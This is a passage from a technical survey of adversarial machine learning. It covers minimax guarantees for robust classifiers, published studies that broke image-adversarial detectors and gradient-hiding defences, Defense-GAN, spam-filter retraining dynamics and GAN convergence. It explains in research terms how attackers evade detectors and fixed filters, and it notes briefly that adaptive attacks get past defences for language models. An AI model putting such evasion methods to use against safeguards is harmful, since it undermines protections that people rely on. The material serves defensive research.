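- The loss is convex, as the usual log loss is.
- The distance d is convex.
- The generator can produce any alteration within the distance limit.
- The class F is convex, which means that mixing the scores of two of its classifiers in any fixed proportions gives another classifier in F.

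The proof resembles von Neumann's case, with probability distributions over altered inputs in place of mixed strategies. The average loss is linear in the attacker's distribution and convex in the classifier, so a general minimax theorem applies. At the resulting equilibrium, one classifier keeps the average loss at or below a certain value under every allowed attack, and one attack causes at least that loss against every classifier in F. The theorem does not determine whether that value is high or low, so it does not guarantee success for either side.

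For linear classifiers with labels y = ±1 and a limit ε on the change to each feature, Bose and colleagues work out the equilibrium exactly. The classifier's weights w* minimise

E[ log(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁)) ],

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The extra term ε‖w‖₁ is the largest drop in score that the attacker can cause, the 0.7 of the three-feature example. If no weight is zero, the attacker's best response is x − y ε sign(w*), which moves all the inputs of a class by the same amount. Suppose two overlapping groups average +1 and −1 on a single feature and ε is 0.3. The attack moves the averages to +0.7 and −0.7. A classifier fitted to the shifted data would have the same weight as before, since the extra term had already allowed for the shift, and the attacker has no better move either. Neither side randomises.

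If the groups averaged only +0.2 and −0.2, the attacker could erase the difference. When the classifier has other features unrelated to this one, it should give this one zero weight. Robust training therefore discards weak evidence, which is one reason it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

The experiments tested the attacker's half of the theory. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 for networks that the attacker could not query. In the first row, the attacker trained against a network of a different design.

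| Target network | Unaltered images | Best earlier attack | Adversarial example game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, ordinary training | 6.8% | 74.0% | 80.2% |
| Wide ResNet, trained on attacks prepared against other networks | 12.8% | 28.8% | 49.9% |
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 12.9% | 17.2% | 21.6% |

Bose and colleagues present these results as a success for the attacker, since their generator beat the earlier methods in every row. The last row is also good evidence for the defender, because a generator built to fool a whole class of classifiers added fewer than nine percentage points to the error rate of a network trained against the worst changes its training procedure could find. The contrast was sharper on MNIST digits, where error rates reached 50% to 87% for four networks trained on attacks prepared against other networks, but only 5.9% for the one trained by Mądry and colleagues'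 method.

Keeping the network secret accounts for much of this. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 56% of images under RobustBench's attacks, which use full knowledge of the network. Bose and colleagues also left open, for future work, whether the stand-in classifier, which learns to withstand the generator during the game, would make a good defence.

### Why both sides may have to randomise

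The four conditions do not all hold for the networks in those experiments. Computing the average of two different networks' scores usually takes a larger network, so networks of a fixed size do not form a convex class. Bose and colleagues concede this but argue that such networks are close enough to convex to approximate the equilibrium. They do not prove this, or that training would find the approximate equilibrium.

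Another difficulty is that a defender wants few errors, but the number of errors is not a convex function of the scores. Meunier and colleagues prove that with a convex loss and a convex set of classifiers, the defender gains nothing by randomising, though the attacker may still need to randomise. But they cite proofs that no convex loss is a reliable substitute for the error rate when an attacker is present. An equilibrium in log loss, which is convex, may therefore not be an equilibrium in the error rate.

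Randomising avoids both problems. A defender can toss a coin between any two classifiers, and the expected error on any input is then the average of their two errors. The set of mixed strategies is therefore convex even when the set of networks is not. This lets Meunier and colleagues prove that the order of moves stops mattering for the error rate itself. In their example of three points on a line, described earlier, the defender had only two classifiers, and with coin tosses the error rate was 3/4 whichever side committed first.

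Randomising protects whichever side has to commit to a strategy. An attacker who knows the defender's probabilities doesn't need to randomise, because they can move each input to where an error is most likely. But an attacker who must choose without seeing the classifier may need to, because the defender could prepare for a predictable pattern. At an equilibrium each side has to withstand the other's best response, so both may have to randomise.

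Meunier and colleagues do not show that the defender always has to randomise. In the three-point example, a defender free to use any rule could give every input the middle point's label and be wrong half the time, whatever the attacker did. The attacker could guarantee the same rate by moving both outer points to the middle, where no rule could tell the classes apart, so neither side would need to randomise. They note that if the classes lie far enough apart, some classifier that never randomises is optimal. For instance, if every input of one class is more than 2ε from every input of the other, labelling by the nearest class is correct after any change of size up to ε. Exactly when a defender needs to randomise remains an open question.

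In practice the gain has been small. Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of up to four networks on CIFAR-10, alternating between training a network on attacks against the whole mixture and adjusting the mixture's probabilities. Under an attack adapted to mixtures, robust accuracy was more than one percentage point higher than for a single adversarially trained network, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. Training two networks took about four times as long as training one, and training four took twelve times as long. They kept the better of two runs for each mixture and said it was hard to draw precise conclusions.

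RobustBench does not accept classifiers that randomise, so its leaderboard can't settle the matter. Its maintainers explain that such defences often make gradients harder to follow without making the classifier much more robust. The record of 73.71% therefore covers only pure strategies, meaning classifiers that don't randomise.

### Changes outside the agreed set

Every guarantee in this section applies to a set of allowed changes that the defender chose before training. Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, show how much can depend on that choice. Ordinary adversarial training computes an attack, holds it fixed and adjusts the classifier. But the attack itself depends on the classifier and will change along with it. Hamm and Mehra took this into account by minimising

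f(u, Z) + (γ/2) ‖∂f(u, Z)/∂Z‖²,

where u stands for the classifier's parameters, Z for the altered inputs, f for the average loss and γ for a constant set by the size of the attack. The second term is large when a small further change to the inputs would raise the loss steeply, which is exactly what the attacker's next step would exploit.

On MNIST, the resulting classifier withstood gradient attacks better than classifiers from ordinary adversarial training, including one retrained over 80 rounds. It was less robust when the attacker used a neural network to produce the changes to the images, a kind of attack it had not encountered in training. It had learned to resist one method of searching for changes, and other methods found different ones.

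Using a different measure of how much an image has changed can also expose a weakness. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 models under three measures of distance and argues that using only one hides their worst failures. Distance limits don't apply to an attacker who generates new images from scratch instead of altering existing ones, as Song and colleagues did to fool adversarially trained classifiers.

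For text, even choosing the set is difficult, because there is no agreed measure of change like the limit of 8/255 of a pixel's range used for images. Benfield and colleagues suggest that a defender who has both the original and disguised versions of a message could measure their similarity and set the threshold there. They add that a mail provider is unlikely to have earlier versions of the spam it receives. The provider would have to choose the threshold by testing several values on past mail, and the next spammer may change a message more than any previous one did.

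## What the guarantees say when the classifier is fixed

In the GAN theorem, the discriminator adjusts its scoring every time the generator changes. A fixed spam filter doesn't, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the attacker's output will come to resemble genuine data.

### Freezing the scores

In the first version of the example with messages of kinds A, B and C, every kind serves the attacker equally well. Against the attacker's original mix, the optimal discriminator scores the three kinds 0.714, 0.5 and 0.286 respectively. If the defender keeps these scores whatever the attacker does, the attacker gets the highest possible average score by sending only As.

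| Attacker's shares of A, B, C | Average frozen score | Divergence from genuine mail (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.436 | 0.066 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.564 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.629 | 0.022 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.714 | 0.216 |

As the attacker moves down the table, its messages at one point match genuine mail exactly, but it keeps going because the average score is still rising. By the end, its messages score well above genuine mail's average of 0.564, and their divergence from genuine mail is more than three times what it was at the start.

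The same reasoning applies to any frozen discriminator. For a fixed D, the generator controls only one part of V,

Σ p_g(x) log(1 − D(x)),

which is a weighted average of fixed numbers, and the attacker chooses the weights. The average is lowest when all the weight is on the lowest number, so the best response is to produce only the inputs with the highest score. In the theorem, the discriminator's reply is what pulls the generator back towards genuine data. Against a stream of As, a recomputed discriminator would lower A's score to 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or 1/3.

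If the discriminator were frozen at the theorem's optimum, it would score every message 1/2. An exact copy of genuine mail would then do no better than any other mix, so the attacker would have no reason to stay at the optimum either.

A filter that only applies a threshold constrains the attacker even less. If the filter in the example blocks everything that scores below 0.4, it catches half of the attacker's original messages, and none once the attacker stops sending Cs. Any mix of As and Bs then passes, and only the payload constraint still limits which mix the attacker can send. The GAN theorem does not show that attackers will beat a fixed classifier, though they may well do so for other reasons.

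### Ten detectors

Most experiments on fixed defences involve images and attackers who make small changes. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from the first seven papers that tried to flag altered images instead of labelling them correctly. They considered three attackers. One doesn't know a detector exists, one knows everything about it, and one knows how it works but has to train a substitute on other data.

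Two of the detectors were neural networks trained to recognise altered images. On MNIST they caught 98.5% and 98% of the altered digits when the attacker didn't know about the detectors. To evade them, Carlini and Wagner treated "altered" as an eleventh label alongside the ten digits. They then ran their usual attack with one of the digits as the target, so any image that received the target label also avoided the label "altered". The attack succeeded every time, and the average Euclidean distance from the original image rose only from 2.05 for an unprotected network to 2.26 and 2.31 for networks with the detectors.

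Keeping the detector's parameters secret hardly helped. When the attacker had to train a substitute detector on a separate half of the data, 98% of the altered images still worked. The changes were about 4% larger than the same attack needed against an unprotected network.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. The designers had mostly tested weak attacks. One detector, which uses the inner layers of a network, caught 99% of images from simple attacks. The best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of images from their stronger attack and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images.

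Another detector relied on the borders of MNIST images, which are nearly always blank in genuine digits. Its designers had noticed that altered digits differed from genuine ones in certain statistical components. Carlini and Wagner found that the difference arose because the attacks had filled the borders with faint grey. It disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank borders. On MNIST, an attacker could evade the detector by leaving those statistical components unchanged.

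A third detector estimated how typical an image was of its label. On CIFAR-10, it scored altered images as more typical than their originals 80% of the time, although the attack was not aimed at the detector. It did better on MNIST, where the attacker had to increase the average distance from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to start noticing the changes.

An attacker with full knowledge evaded all ten detectors. Five made the attacker's task no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple datasets. One attack failed at first, and the detector still caught 60% of altered images. An evaluator who stopped there would have judged that detector a success, but Carlini and Wagner then evaded it by replacing the loss function.

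### Defences that hide the gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined all nine papers at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that claimed without proof to resist a white-box attacker. Seven of the defenses relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the limits each paper had set for its attacker.

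The seven defences did this in three ways, and each way had its own remedy:

- Some defences include a step with no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces a pixel value of 0.66 with the digits 1111110000, which stay the same under a tiny change and then jump. The attacker runs the real defence to get its output but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
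- Some defences make random changes to the image or the network, so a gradient computed for one draw misleads on the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws. For one defence, ten were enough.
- Some defences pass the image through a long loop of computations, in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. The attacker can rewrite the problem so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop.

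One randomised defence resizes and pads each image at random. Its designers had dismissed an attack on the full range of random choices as "computationally impossible", and their own strongest attack left an accuracy of 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to zero by averaging the gradient over the random choices, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the altered image fooled the classifier ten times out of ten. A single altered image fooled practically all of the possible classifiers, so randomising gave none of the protection that it does in Meunier and colleagues' three-point example.

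The claims of the other two papers, which both used adversarial training, held up. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel could change by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other network kept 15% when the limit was half as large, close to the 16% its designers had reported.

### Defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks

These failures led designers to test their defences against adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of papers doing so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and got past all of them. In twelve cases the designers acknowledged that the attacks worked, and in the other they did not reply.

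The table gives examples from both studies. The random resizing defence used ImageNet photographs and the others CIFAR-10. The rows also differ in how much the attacker could change each pixel, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Defence | Tested by | Accuracy under the designers' attacks | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Athalye and colleagues | 80% | 30% |
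| Random resizing and padding | Athalye and colleagues | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean up the image | Athalye and colleagues | 46% | 9% |
| Network that keeps only its strongest signals, with adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | 50% | 0.16% |
| Group of networks whose answers form an error-correcting code | Tramèr and colleagues | 57% | under 5% |
| Group of networks trained to disagree | Tramèr and colleagues | 48.4% | 0% |
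| Mixing each image with others before classifying it | Tramèr and colleagues | about 57% | 43.9% |

The last defence kept a fairly high accuracy only because its designers had built it on a robust classifier, which scored 42.5% without any mixing. Two of the other defences, with 30% and 0.16% in the table, did worse than adversarial training alone, probably because their designers had trained the networks on weak attacks, which did little to prepare them for strong ones.

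Most of the successful attacks were simple. The networks trained to disagree lost most of their accuracy when the attack took more and larger steps. Another defence, designed for attackers who change a small number of pixels by any amount, reportedly kept 75% accuracy on MNIST with up to 55 pixels changed. Earlier research had shown that changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people see a different digit, so a defence with that accuracy would have to keep some labels that people no longer agreed with. The attack on this defence succeeded with a median of 14.8 changed pixels, about as many as an attack on an unprotected network needs.

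One of the thirteen, *The Odds are Odd*, is a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks how much the network's raw scores shift, on the theory that altered images are less stable than genuine ones. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of altered images. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until its raw scores matched those of a genuine image from another category. After they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none of the altered images. This attack did imitate genuine data, but only in the ten raw scores that the detector uses, and the image still looked like the original.

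These studies do not give a failure rate for defences in general. Athalye and colleagues covered every paper at one conference that met their criteria, so their sample is the hardest to dismiss. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, but they did so before knowing the results and reported all of them. They also stressed that each attack had to be tailored to its target and that no automatic procedure could replace this tailoring. A defence that withstands a standard set of attacks may therefore still be weak. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks also get past recently published defences for language models.

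### A generator as the defence

One of the seven defences that hid the gradient was itself a GAN. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, trained a generator on unaltered images and placed it in front of the classifier. For each incoming image x, the defence searches for the random input z that minimises

‖G(z) − x‖²,

using 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starting points. It then discards x and gives the classifier the generated image G(z) instead.

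The argument for this design drew on the GAN theorem. If the generator has learned the distribution of genuine images, it can reproduce almost any of them, so they should lose very little. An attacker's alterations do not come from that distribution, so Samangouei and colleagues expected the generator to leave them out. They also expected the search loop to protect the system against white-box attackers, who would have to trace the gradient back through all 200 steps.

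With the defence, four classifiers kept 91.6% to 98.9% accuracy on MNIST under Carlini and Wagner's attack, compared with 3.2% to 14.1% without it. On Fashion-MNIST, a harder collection of clothing images, accuracy was lower both with and without an attack.

Athalye and colleagues first asked what would happen if the search were perfect and always found the closest image the generator could make. They looked for an attack among the generator's own images by minimising

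‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)),

where ℓ is a loss that falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong label. They found such an image every time, with changes only about one and a half times as large as an unprotected classifier requires. A perfect search would return that image untouched, and the classifier would get it wrong. The GAN theorem concerns whether a generator's images follow the genuine distribution, and a classifier can still be wrong about some of those images.

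In practice the search was imperfect, which partly saved the defence. It tended to return an image slightly different from the one the attacker had prepared, and the difference was often enough to spoil the attack. Athalye and colleagues switched to approximating the gradient and fooled the system 45% of the time, leaving it with 55% accuracy. Carlini later presented the remaining cases as an open challenge.

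In the 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense*, Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) again searched among the generator's images, but required each candidate to keep fooling the classifier on average over 100 small random disturbances. An attack that survives those disturbances usually also survives the errors of the defence's search. The attack reduced accuracy to 3%, or 5% with the settings Samangouei and colleagues had recommended. It also had a stricter limit, since no image could change by more than the average change in the earlier attack.

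Jalal and colleagues then used the generator to train a classifier instead of shielding one. They searched for pairs of very similar generated images that received different labels, and trained the classifier on these pairs as well as on ordinary attacks. Against gradient attacks on MNIST limited to a Euclidean distance of 1.5, accuracy rose from the previous best of 91.88% to 96.26%. This figure deserves some caution for the same reasons as the earlier ones. The approach does have an advantage over Defense-GAN, because it doesn't depend on a search that the attacker can't follow.

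### Why detection is not an easy way out

Many of the failed defences were based on the idea that detecting an altered image should be easier than working out what it originally showed. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that this advantage is limited, because any detector that withstands changes up to a distance ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2.

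A detector here is a classifier that can also refuse to answer. It is robust on a genuine input if it labels that input correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or refuses. The new classifier works in two steps:

1. It runs the detector on the input and uses the detector's label if there is one.
2. If the detector refuses, the classifier searches within ε/2 of the input for a point that the detector accepts, and uses the label of that point.

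Suppose an attacker has moved a genuine input by at most ε/2. The search in the second step must then find a point that the detector accepts, because the genuine input is within reach and the detector accepts it. Any point the search finds is at most ε/2 from the altered input, so it is at most ε from the genuine one. The detector is robust at that distance and has accepted the point, so the point's label must be correct.

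For example, suppose genuine inputs of one class are at 0 on a line and those of another class are at 1. The detector labels anything within 0.1 of either point and rejects the rest, so it withstands changes of up to 0.8. If an attacker moves an input from 0 to 0.4, the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches within 0.4 of that input, from 0 to 0.8, where the detector accepts only points close to 0, and gives the right answer. If the attacker moved the input to 0.5, the search would reach both 0.1 and 0.9 and would not determine which class was right. The classifier's guarantee therefore covers only half the distance that the detector's does. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

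Conversely, a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2 can become a detector for changes up to ε by rejecting any input within ε/2 of a point it labels differently. This detector also rejects some unaltered inputs, so its accuracy without an attack falls to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

For a neural network, the search in either construction would take far too long to be practical, so Tramèr offers the theorem mainly as a way to check claims. The construction needs no additional training data, and the evidence he cites suggests that lack of data limits robust classifiers more than lack of computing power does. If a detector's claimed results imply a classifier far better than any known, either its designers have unknowingly made a breakthrough or the claim is wrong.

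Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied such a breakthrough. A detector published by Raghuram and colleagues in 2021 wrongly flagged 20% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, missed 19% of attacks, and used a classifier with a 5% error rate. Even if those errors never overlap, the detector and classifier together handle at least 56% of images correctly for changes up to a Euclidean distance of 4. The theorem then implies a classifier with 56% accuracy for changes up to 2, but the best one that Tramèr knew of had an accuracy of 10%. The same paper claimed to detect changes to MNIST digits that were larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different one. With changes that large, an attacker could often replace one digit with another.

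A detector that passes this check may still fail. *The Odds are Odd* was one of the two detectors whose claims looked plausible when compared with the best classifiers, but Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to zero. The check also becomes easier to pass as robust classifiers improve, and it depends on the belief that extra computation when classifying an input would not help much. Tramèr says nobody knows whether this is true. Extra computation does help a lot for some artificial problems built from cryptography.

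The theorem also requires a true measure of distance, in which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The usual measure of the size of a patch stuck on an image does not satisfy this condition. The theorem does not cover attackers who generate a new input from scratch.

### What a fixed classifier can still promise

None of these broken defences came with a proof. Athalye and colleagues excluded two ICLR papers with provable guarantees and a third that claimed to resist only black-box attackers. Defenders can fairly reply that these failures show how unreliable tests are, whereas a certified classifier's proof covers every attack within its limits, including ones not yet invented.

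The accuracy that defenders can prove under attack is lower than the accuracy they can measure. One of the best certified classifiers that Tramèr considered had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. At the same limit, the best uncertified classifier of the time scored about 79% under attack. A certified detector reached 37% for changes twice as large, up to 8/255, which is within two percentage points of what Tramèr's theorem predicts from the certified classifier. These figures date from 2020 and 2021. A certificate also applies only to the kinds of change it was proved for, as Song and colleagues showed when their newly generated digits fooled certified classifiers.

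Limits on access can protect a fixed classifier too, if they hold in practice. Athalye and colleagues argue that a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker submit queries and know the network's design and training method. They see no point in assuming limited computing power, since making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not prevent it. But they accept that a defender might keep the trained parameters secret. How much this secrecy helps varies a great deal. It made almost no difference for the detectors that Carlini and Wagner copied, but Tramèr and colleagues report that even the best attacks prepared on a substitute model typically succeed less than half the time.

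Query limits matter especially when a fixed classifier randomises. Tramèr and colleagues found that one of their thirteen defences mislabelled even unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time by chance. An attacker could resubmit the same input until it was mislabelled. At a rate of 10%, 22 attempts would give the attacker about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. A limit of one attempt would stop most of these attacks, provided that the owner could recognise repeated attempts from different accounts. If the owner also blocks accounts whose queries look suspicious, the classifier is no longer fixed.

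## Whether repeated retraining reaches an equilibrium

In the three-message example, when the classifier's scores were frozen, the attacker ended up sending only As. A defender who retrains can respond by refitting the scores on genuine mail and the attacks they have seen. The attacker then picks the kind with the highest new score. What happens over repeated rounds depends on how many old attacks the defender keeps.

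### Forgetting old attacks

Suppose the defender keeps only the attacks from the latest round, which are all As. A's score drops to 1/3, while B and C rise to 1 because the training data no longer contain any B or C attacks. The attacker switches to B. The next refit lowers B to 0.3/(0.3 + 1) = 0.23 and puts A back at 1. The cycle never ends, and from the second round on, the attacker always has a message with the highest possible score, 1.

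The defender also loses genuine mail. If the filter blocks everything below 0.4, as before, and the attacker rotates through A, B and C, the filter blocks 50%, 30% and 20% of genuine mail in turn. It never catches an attack, because by the time the filter blocks one kind, the attacker has switched to another. The filter that Dalvi and colleagues retrained swung between two levels of performance for much the same reason.

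Keeping two rounds of attacks would not help. With As and Bs in the training data, C scores 1. After the attacker uses C, the As drop out of the training data and score 1 again. The attacker only needs more disguises than the number of rounds the defender keeps, and a spammer can word a message in thousands of ways.

### Remembering all of them

Now suppose the defender keeps all past attacks and gives them the same total weight as genuine mail. The attacker again starts with A and breaks ties alphabetically.

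| Round | Attacker sends | Average of all attacks so far (A, B, C) | Scores after retraining (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1, 0, 0 | 0.333, 1, 1 |
| 2 | B | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.500, 0.375, 1 |
| 3 | C | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.600, 0.474, 0.375 |
| 4 | A | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.500, 0.545, 0.444 |
| 5 | B | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.556, 0.429, 0.500 |
| 6 | A | 0.5, 0.33, 0.17 | 0.500, 0.474, 0.545 |
| 10 | A | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.500, 0.500, 0.500 |

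After ten rounds, the attacker's average matches the genuine shares exactly and every score is 1/2, as at the optimum of the GAN theorem. The next message unbalances the average again, but the imbalances shrink over time. The attacker's best option scores 0.545 after round 6 and 0.516 after round 16. The best option can never score below 1/2, because at least one kind of message is always no more common in the attacker's record than in genuine mail.

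Keeping old attacks in the training data helps because it makes each step small, as the GAN convergence proof requires. The attacker still switches to a different kind of message every round, but after n rounds, adding one more changes the average over past attacks by only about 1/n.

Fictitious play means responding to an opponent's whole record instead of their last move. In the full version, both sides do this, so the attacker would also respond to the average of all past classifiers. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in a zero-sum game with finitely many moves, the averages approach equilibrium play, even though the individual moves may keep changing. In *Fictitious GAN*, Ge, Xia and colleagues (2018) trained each network of a GAN against a mixture of its opponent's past versions. They proved that the average of the generators' outputs approaches the distribution of genuine data. The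 proof assumes that each side finds a best response every round, which training a network only approximates.

Convergence of the average matters to a mail provider because the total amount of spam that gets through in a year depends on the average. But the equilibrium may still be a bad one for the defender. Which equilibrium retraining approaches depends on the payload constraint. If the attacker can use every kind of message, a defender that remembers everything ends up with a filter that does no better than guessing. If A messages cannot carry the payload, the attacker moves between B and C instead, and the average and the scores approach the equilibrium worked out earlier for that case.

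### Retraining until no attack is new

A defender can also run these rounds against a simulated attacker before releasing the classifier. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) proposed this in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*. The defender trains a classifier, computes the attacker's best version of each malicious example, adds any new versions to the training data, and trains again. The procedure stops when every best version is already in the data. They proved that under natural conditions the procedure minimises an upper bound on the adversarial risk, which is the classifier's loss when the attacker responds optimally.

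When the procedure stops, the training loss is at least as large as the loss under attack, because the training data already contain the attacker's best version of every malicious example. The loss on that version is one term in the training loss, and the other terms cannot be negative. This bound holds only if every added version counts in full and the simulated attacker finds the true best response, although Li and colleagues extend the result to approximate attacks. If there are finitely many possible inputs, the procedure must eventually stop, because every round that doesn't end it adds a new example to the training data.

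The bound can be loose. In the three-message example, suppose the attacker's original message is a C. The procedure adds an A, then a B, and stops with scores of 0.333, 0.231 and 0.167. The attacker's best choice is A, which is already in the data. The training loss on the three versions adds up to 0.85, while the loss under attack is 0.41. Worse, every score is below 1/2 because three versions of one attack outweigh the genuine mail. A filter with its threshold at 1/2 would therefore block everything. Counting genuine mail and the attack equally, the total loss is 1.75, compared with 1.39 for a filter that gives every message a score of 1/2.

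This case is hard because the attacker can change freely from any kind to any other. Results were much more encouraging in Li and colleagues' own experiments, where their method did almost as well as algorithms that optimise the adversarial risk directly and did not greatly reduce overall accuracy.

### Why small steps can go in circles

So far the classifier has been fully retrained in every round. In GAN training, both networks are updated in small steps, and the discriminator is rarely at its optimum. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, studied the effect of these incremental updates in about the simplest game possible, which they called the Dirac-GAN.

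Every genuine item in this game is the number 0. The generator always outputs a single number θ, and the discriminator gives each input x the score ψx, where a high score now means "generated". The discriminator adjusts ψ to raise

L(θ, ψ) = f(ψθ) + f(0), with f(t) = −log(1 + e⁻ᵗ),

and the generator adjusts θ to lower it. The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0. The discriminator's simplicity does no harm here, because Mescheder and colleagues show that the best discriminator of this form measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence as well as an unlimited one would.

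If both sides follow their gradients in very small steps, they change at the rates

dθ/dt = −f′(ψθ) · ψ and dψ/dt = f′(ψθ) · θ.

The squared distance from the equilibrium, θ² + ψ², therefore changes at the rate

2θ · dθ/dt + 2ψ · dψ/dt = −2f′(ψθ)θψ + 2f′(ψθ)θψ = 0.

The distance stays the same forever, so the two sides circle the equilibrium without getting any closer.

Suppose θ starts at 1 and ψ at 0. The discriminator learns to score positive numbers as fake, which pushes θ down. When θ reaches 0, the generator copies the data perfectly, but the discriminator's slope is at its steepest, so θ continues below 0. The discriminator then has to unlearn that slope and learn the opposite one. A spam filter has the same problem if it still penalises words that spammers have stopped using.

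If both sides update at the same time with step size h, each update multiplies their squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + h²f′(ψθ)², so larger steps drive them away faster. Near the equilibrium f′ is about 1/2, so with h = 0.2 the distance doubles in roughly 140 steps. Mescheder and colleagues found that the two sides moved in stable cycles when they took turns updating.

The Dirac-GAN drops two assumptions of the convergence proposition in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, because its discriminator doesn't reach its optimum before each update and its generator adjusts a parameter instead of adjusting the distribution directly. All its genuine data sit at one point, whereas earlier work had proved that training converges near an equilibrium when the data spread smoothly over the whole space. Mescheder and colleagues argue that photographs are closer to the Dirac-GAN, because realistic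 images probably occupy only a thin slice of all possible pixel values.

### Flattening the discriminator

One cure is to charge the discriminator for having a slope. If it pays a penalty of (γ/2)ψ², the squared distance changes at the rate −2γψ² instead of 0. The circle becomes a spiral towards the equilibrium, and with γ = 1 the rotation near the equilibrium disappears. For general networks, Mescheder and colleagues proposed the penalty

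R₁ = (γ/2) · E[‖∇ₓD(x)‖²],

which averages the squared slope of the score over genuine data. A second version, R₂, averages it over generated data.

They proved that gradient training with either penalty converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium and takes small enough steps. The theorem still requires a generator that can reproduce the genuine distribution exactly, a discriminator that can detect any departure from that distribution near the equilibrium, and some technical conditions on the networks.

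Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, extended this to a loss that compares each generated image with a genuine one,

E[ f(D(G(z)) − D(x)) ].

Under the ordinary loss, a generator can do well by pushing all its images just past a single boundary, even if they leave out much of the genuine variety. The paired comparison keeps a boundary close to each genuine image. Huang and colleagues proved that training on the paired loss can fail to converge without a penalty, but converges with an R₁ or R₂ penalty if it starts near the equilibrium.

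Huang and colleagues' own experiment shows that training can diverge even when the theorem guarantees local convergence. They used a collection of images with 1,000 equally common types and first applied the penalty to genuine data alone, which the theorem says is enough. Training diverged quickly, and varying the penalty's strength from 0.1 to 100 didn't stabilise it. Huang and colleagues explain that training is very unlikely to start near the equilibrium, and that a strong discriminator can behave badly on generated images even when its slope on genuine ones is small. When they also applied the penalty to generated images, training was stable and the generator produced all 1,000 types. With the ordinary loss and the same two penalties, it produced 693.

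The bigger difficulty in applying these results to attackers is that somebody has to impose the penalty. A person training a GAN controls both networks and wants them to converge, but a mail provider controls only the classifier and has no reason to flatten it to help a spammer's imitation converge. The provider might flatten it for its own protection, since small changes to an input affect a flatter score less, but it would then choose the strength of the penalty for its own purposes.

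### Games with no equilibrium to reach

The standard kinds of GAN always have an equilibrium if the generator can copy the genuine distribution, because a perfect copy and a discriminator that gives every input the same score are best responses to each other. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) drops the assumption that the generator can do this. An equilibrium may then not exist, in which case even a perfect training method can't find one.

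A simplified case shows why. Genuine data follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and the generator can produce bell curves with any centre but a standard deviation of at most 1. At an equilibrium, the generator would have to match the genuine data as closely as it can, with a curve centred on 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best discriminator against that curve, with high scores meaning "genuine", gives an output of 0 a score of 0.33, 2 a score of 0.69 and 3 a score of 0.94, because the generator produces too few extreme values. But if the discriminator keeps those scores, the generator does better by shifting its curve to 3. The discriminator then marks that side as fake, and the generator moves to the other side.

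Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that no equilibrium exists in this setting for the original GAN and give similar results for versions based on the Wasserstein distance. But the Wasserstein versions do have an equilibrium if the genuine curve is narrower than any the generator can produce.

The proof covers only pure strategies, and randomising can restore an equilibrium, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. In the simplified case, an attacker could draw the centre of the curve at random from a bell curve with variance 3, then draw the output from a bell curve with variance 1 around that centre. The variances add up to 4, so the outputs match the distribution of the genuine data exactly. Randomising also explains why the three-message example with a payload constraint had an equilibrium. The attacker could not copy genuine mail, but could mix Bs and Cs in any proportion.

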